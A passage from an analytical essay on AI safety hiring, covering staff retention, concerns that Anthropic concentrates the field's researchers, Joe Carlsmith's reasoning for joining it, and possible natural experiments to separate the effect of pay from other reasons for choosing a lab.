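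A lab could publish how many safety staff it had at the start of each year and how many of them were still there at the end, without naming anyone. Separate figures for people with large and small unvested grants would show much more about how unvested equity affects retention, though in a small team they might reveal what individuals own.

### Does Anthropic have too many of them?

Some people in the field worry that Anthropic has absorbed too much of its talent. Carlsmith set out several versions of this concern when he announced that he was joining the company:

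- People who work together may come to think alike and miss the same dangers.
- Researchers may hesitate to criticise a company that employs their friends and might one day employ them.
- If the most admired people all work at Anthropic, ambitious newcomers may treat a job there as the main sign of success.
- Some of its researchers might do more good at an organisation that has fewer.
- A serious mistake at Anthropic would affect a large part of the field at once.

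The headcounts only weakly support the idea that Anthropic dominates by numbers. Without OpenAI and xAI, Olson's total is about 170 people, all at Anthropic and Google DeepMind. If DeepMind has 40 of them, Anthropic has about 130, or roughly one in seven of the technical safety researchers in the combined count. Anthropic's share of the most experienced people may be much larger, which would matter more because charities find them hardest to replace.

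Carlsmith accepted that the concern was real and thought safety researchers should consider carefully whether they would be more useful at a nonprofit, a government body or another company. But he judged that his own work, on how Anthropic's Claude models should behave, was notably better suited to Anthropic than to anywhere else. He also saw some benefit in having many colleagues with similar interests, but wrote that beyond these reasons he was "mostly just biting the bullet".

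His answer is convincing for an unusual job like his, since an outsider can write about how Claude should behave but can't help decide it. It is less convincing for someone who studies methods that also work on freely available models, because that person could do much of the same research at a charity or university.

It also leaves part of the problem unsolved, because the harm from concentration falls mostly on other people. Suppose a researcher would do 10 units of good at a lab and nine at a charity. If one more like-minded recruit makes each of 100 colleagues slightly less likely to question a shared assumption, and so reduces the good each does by 0.02 units, the lab job adds only eight units overall. A researcher who counted only their own work would still choose the lab, so a hundred people could each make a sensible choice and leave the field worse off.

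Carlsmith considered a broader objection, that people worried about AI shouldn't work at a company that may be making the danger worse. He thought Anthropic probably did more good than harm, though he was less sure than he would have liked. He felt worse about an AI industry without the company, but added that a fair comparison should include what its staff would be doing instead. Anthropic's estimated 130 safety researchers could staff four organisations the size of METR.

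He did not think that whether a company was harmful settled whether someone should work there. Someone who joins a harmful organisation will usually strengthen it, but one person's work there can still do more good than harm. A large pay offer makes this harder to judge, because it gives the person an incentive to believe they are the exception.

Others argue that slowing or stopping frontier AI should be the priority, and that people can do this best from outside the labs, which will resist. Carlsmith replied that a slowdown is useful partly because it gives researchers time to make AI safe, so someone has to do that research. He also thought labs could help bring about a slowdown by sharing evidence of danger and supporting regulation, but he was wary of any plan that relied on Anthropic doing so at a crippling cost to its business.

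For someone with offers from a lab and a charity, the most useful question is probably what they could do in one job but not the other. They might choose the lab to study the inner workings of an unreleased model, or the charity to criticise labs publicly.

### Separating pay from other reasons

Carlsmith said he joined Anthropic because the work was important, he would learn how labs really operate, and he could work with people likely to put alignment methods into practice. He didn't mention pay, but people rarely cite money when they explain such a decision in public. Statements like his can therefore show that other reasons exist, but not how much pay mattered.

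Better evidence would come from cases where one attraction changed and the others stayed roughly the same. Several such changes have already happened.

| Attraction | Change that could reveal its effect |
|---|---|
| Equity | Anthropic offered a much less generous donation match to people who joined after 2024 |
| Salary | METR raised its advertised technical pay by about 80% between 2023 and 2026 |
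| Model access | Anthropic and OpenAI promised outside evaluators near-employee access in September 2026 |
| Colleagues | Jan Leike moved from OpenAI to Anthropic in 2024 |

The change to Anthropic's donation match may be the most informative evidence. Someone who joined in early 2025 got much the same computers, colleagues and mission as someone who had joined a few months earlier, but a much smaller match. If recruits who planned to give away most of their money became harder to hire, the value of the equity must have mattered even to people who didn't want it for themselves. But Anthropic's share price was rising quickly, which would have hidden some of the effect.

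METR could check whether candidates accepted its offers more often after it raised salaries. It would have to account for how much pay at the labs grew over the same years, since an 80% raise may not have been enough to keep up. A flat acceptance rate might mean that salary doesn't matter, or that METR would have lost many more people without the raise.

The effect of computing power would be the easiest to test by experiment. A funder could give large amounts of computing time to a random half of the research groups that applied, then count how many people left each group for a lab over the next three years. If far fewer left the groups that received it, donors could keep researchers in independent work without matching the value of a lab's stock.
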